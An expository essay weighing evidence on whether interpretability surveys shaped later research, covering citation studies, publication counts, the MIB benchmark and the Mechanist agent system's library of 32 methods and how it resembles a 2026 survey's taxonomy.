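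Interpretability papers did well on most measures. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences has a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. According to the classifier, most citations to interpretability papers came from work on other topics. Among respondents who worked on something else, 60% said interpretability research had given them ideas. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but still possible. Those who worked on interpretability were more sceptical than the rest.

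Interpretability research had less influence on the best-known work. Mosbach and colleagues found that 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper. This count is approximate because it relies on Semantic Scholar's automatic classification of influence.

These results are good evidence that interpretability research matters to other researchers, but not that surveys do. The study measures the influence of interpretability papers as a group, and doesn't test whether a survey's readers go on to use the methods it features. A survey can also collect many citations without changing anyone's methods, because it is a convenient reference for an introduction. Mosbach and colleagues found that even influential interpretability papers received most of their citations as background.

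Semantic Scholar labels citations by purpose, so researchers could check how often papers cite a survey for its methods and whether those papers then use a technique the survey recommended. This would be more informative than counting citations, though it wouldn't prove that the survey caused the choice.

The period and venues also fit the question poorly. The conference papers stop in 2023, before the surveys that gave patching and autoencoders their own rows. The starting set leaves out the main machine learning conferences and the forums and company blogs where much mechanistic work first appeared. Mosbach and colleagues point out this omission, and their questionnaire partly makes up for it because respondents could name work from anywhere. Of the papers respondents named as influences, more than a third analysed representations, 24% involved probing, and nearly a quarter proposed new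 interpretability methods, such as interventions or steering.

Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues asked respondents what the field lacked. A quarter of the answers mentioned a unified understanding or a view of the big picture, and a tenth mentioned agreement on which methods to trust. Earlier interpretability surveys hadn't settled these issues for the people who gave those answers.

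### What publication counts can show

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted papers instead of citations. A Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. "Explainable artificial intelligence" returned 934, 1,274 and 1,963 for the same years. Mechanistic work seems to have grown much faster, but from a very low base.

They describe two problems with such searches. A search misses relevant papers that don't use the term or that appeared on a blog (exclusion), and it picks up mechanistic explanations from other sciences (broadness). In PubMed, a database of medical research, most results were about medicine, including a study that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain tumour. Adding "machine learning" to the search reduces broadness but makes exclusion worse.

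The figures are also hard to reconcile. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report 23 publications for 2024 both with and without "machine learning" in the search. They give a total of 24 for the broader search in April 2025, but their yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35. They may have run the searches on different days. Mosbach and colleagues used a much wider definition and counted 477 interpretability papers at two conferences over six years.

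Even an accurate count of papers that use the label "mechanistic" would be weak evidence of the surveys' influence. It would lump patching, probing and dictionary learning together. If the count rose after a survey appeared, the survey could have contributed to the growth or been written in response to it.

### Advice that researchers ignored

The 2022 survey is a better test of influence because Räuker and colleagues asked for things most of the field wasn't doing. The shared benchmarks they most wanted took about three years to appear. Their complaint about untested hypotheses still applied in 2025, according to Sharkey and colleagues. They also thought circuits received too much attention, but researchers later developed several new ways of finding them.

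The survey's recommendation to learn from continual learning, modularity and adversarial robustness had even less visible effect on later taxonomies. Two years later, Bereska and Gavves's table still consisted almost entirely of post hoc methods. Research in those other areas continued, but it didn't become part of the standard toolkit.

The advice may have had an effect despite the delay, since good benchmarks take time to build and there were fewer finished methods to compare in 2022. Marks and colleagues had also come fairly close to the survey's debugging test by 2024. But research teams could make major decisions without surveys, as when DeepMind's team gave autoencoder research a lower priority because of its own experiments.

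Later authors knew about the survey. Mosbach and colleagues cite it for the criticism that interpretability research rarely leads to better models, one of the claims they set out to examine. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites it among works that pursue understanding for its own sake and typically treat the field as an observational science. This is an odd description, because the survey called for tools to diagnose and debug real systems. A citation therefore doesn't show that later authors engaged with the survey's main argument.

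### Where surveys did have an effect

There is stronger evidence that the surveys influenced evaluation than that they influenced the choice of techniques. Mueller and colleagues called for shared tests in their 2024 survey. Mueller then led the work on the MIB benchmark, which the BlackboxNLP workshop used for its 2025 contest. This is a documented link between a survey's argument and other teams' work, although Mueller might have built the benchmark even without the survey.

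Surveys have also given researchers ways to describe their work. Bereska and Gavves adopted the 2022 survey's term "inner interpretability", and Anthropic's researchers used the open-problems paper's steps to explain circuit tracing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify methods by the part of the network they cover, by task, and by whether they observe or intervene. Two of these criteria closely resemble the main ones in the 2022 and April 2024 surveys.

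The surveys seem to have had a real but limited influence by giving researchers a common vocabulary, which makes it easier to compare studies and teach the subject. Researchers were already patching activations and training autoencoders before the surveys had categories for these techniques, so the vocabulary doesn't explain why they started using them.

### An AI agent's library of methods

A taxonomy can affect research more directly through software that needs an explicit list of methods. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that does interpretability research. People set the goals and the standards for success, and the agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. The agent that designs experiments has a library of 32 methods in eleven families.

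The agent chooses methods from the library by reading instructions. Each family comes with a summary of its strengths, its limitations and the situations it suits. Each method has working code and a guide to its inputs, settings, outputs and evaluation, with common failures and possible remedies. If a method fails, the agent can change its settings, revise it or switch to another. The instructions also suggest first screening many components with magnitude and gradient methods, which need little compute, and then using exact interventions, which can need a lot, on a shortlist.

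One of the paper's case studies follows this pattern. It examines how a model distinguishes facts from what somebody believes, for example when James wrongly thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. Mechanist ranked the attention heads of Pythia-1B with a gradient-based score, then set the output of the top candidates to zero. Disabling one head in layer 4 reduced the model's accuracy at reporting people's beliefs from 86% to 34%, with little effect on its predictions of ordinary text. Disabling random sets of heads for comparison changed little.

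Six of the eleven families have the same names as the six groups of locating methods in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey first posted in January 2026:

| Family in Mechanist | Examples in the library | Counterpart in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Tuned lens | Same name |
| Magnitude analysis | Finding neurons specific to one language | Same name |
| Probing | Probes on the residual stream or autoencoder features | Same name |
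| Gradient detection | Gradients for inputs, internal outputs or weights | Same name |
| Causal attribution | Activation patching, ablation, attribution patching | Same name |
| Circuit discovery | ACDC | Same name |
| Representation and parameter analysis | Steering vectors | Partly covered by a group of steering methods |
| Feature dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoders, transcoders | Autoencoder features are an object of study, not a method |
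| SHAP | Shapley values for parts of the input | None among the method groups |
| Neural feature learning | Finding the directions a network's weights emphasise | None among the method groups |
| Multimodal-specific interpretability | Describing image neurons in words | None among the method groups |

"Probing" and "circuit discovery" are common terms, so those matches are weak evidence of influence. The match on "magnitude analysis", which ranks components by the size of their weights or activations, is stronger evidence because neither the 2022 survey nor Bereska and Gavves's table has a category with that name. Zhang and colleagues and the Mechanist team both divide magnitude analysis into static parameters, dynamic components and layer-wise representations, and both use language-specific neurons as an example.

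Mechanist resembles the survey in structure as well as in method names. It draws on a database of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms, sorted by object of study, application and method, and the survey has the same three parts. Both works use the phrase "interpretable objects". The library also includes methods from papers by some of the survey's authors.

Wang and colleagues don't explain where the families came from. They don't cite the survey, though they cite Bereska and Gavves's as background. Judging only from the similarities, it seems likely that they borrowed the scheme or that both teams used a common source. If they borrowed it, they adapted it by adding five families, including input attribution and autoencoders.

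Most of the library's familiar methods were standard before either work appeared, so the survey can't be why researchers adopted patching or probing. It may have influenced how the library is arranged. But the library has no family for continual learning, adversarial training or modularity, all of which the 2022 survey recommended.

The library could still affect which methods people use next. In one test, Mechanist and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had to check claims from 16 recent papers without seeing the papers. When an experiment required recursive feature machines, a relatively specialised method, Mechanist used them, while Claude Code substituted a more common steering method. Human judges scored Mechanist about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code on the four aspects of reliability they assessed. The two systems also differ in other ways, and Wang and colleagues don't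 report testing Mechanist without the library, so it is unclear how much the library contributed to the higher scores.

The database may give a taxonomy more influence than the library does. Wang and colleagues intend it to help Mechanist find little-studied combinations of method, component and task that could become new projects. The way the taxonomy divides the literature partly determines which combinations look neglected. Removing the database made Mechanist's hypotheses less varied, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a different taxonomy would have changed them.
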